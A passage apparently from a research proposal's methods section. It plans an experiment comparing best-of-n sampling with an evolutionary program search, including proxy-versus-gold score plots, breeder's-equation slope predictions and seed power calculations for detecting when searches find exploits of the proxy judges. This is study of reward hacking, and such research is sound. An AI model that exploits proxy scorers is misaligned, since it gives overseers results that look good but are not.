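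Best-of-n would get the same number of tokens, which at six samples per proposal means about 1,200 independent programs for every search of 200 proposals. The researchers would plot every seed's winners by re-run proxy score and gold score. They could also use the breeder's equation to predict the slope of the archive's curve in advance. For this, they would measure the variances of quality and inherited error among random edits of a few programs, using a separate set of workloads. A curve well below the predicted slope would mean that error builds up faster than the simple model allows.

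Sixty seeds per setting would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two settings. If 5% of seeds find an exploit, there would also be a 95% chance that at least one of the sixty does. A first version with only the fresh-noise and inherited-error judges, one parent and one edit size would need 72,000 candidates, fewer than the 120,000 that Oved and colleagues logged with GPT-5 mini.
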